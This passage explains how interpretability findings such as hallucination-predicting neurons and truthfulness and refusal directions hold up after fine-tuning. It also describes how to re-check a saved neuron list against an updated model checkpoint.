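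A neuron's typical activation may change even if the neuron keeps carrying the same concept. *H-Neurons* (2025) describes neurons that help to predict when a model will make something up. Classifiers trained on these neurons in instruction-tuned models also worked on the base models, and the neurons' weights had changed relatively little between the two. But activation levels often shift during fine-tuning, so the researchers couldn't rely on the same cut-off for a positive result, and anyone who reuses a neuron as a detector has to recalibrate it.

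Directions can change too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that the direction for truthfulness was very similar before and after fine-tuning and could be reused to steer the model, but the direction for refusing a request differed and transferred poorly. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines connections between components. It reports that base and instruction-tuned models shared about 65% of the connections ranked most important for anchoring, the influence of a number in the prompt on the model's answer.

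### Checking a list after an update

A list of positions should name the exact checkpoint it came from. Wilam makes the general point that a neuron list describes the checkpoint at which it was made. The list stays valid for a released model whose weights don't change. If the developer replaces the weights under the same model name, the listed positions may still exist but refer to neurons with different roles.

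After fine-tuning, a quick first check is to compare each listed value vector with its earlier version. Low similarity is a good reason to search again. High similarity suggests that the vector still promotes much the same words, but later layers may now respond to it differently, and its key may be active on different text. A proper test of a politics list is to steer the updated model with the old list, a newly found list and a random set of the same size, using the same prompts for all three.

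For neurons used as detectors, the new list should be compared with the old one, allowing for variation between repeated searches of the same model. If two searches of the old checkpoint share 84% of their neurons, an overlap of 80% with the updated model is a small change, while an overlap of 50% is a large one. A model trained from scratch needs a new search, which can reuse the keywords and example texts but not the old neuron positions.
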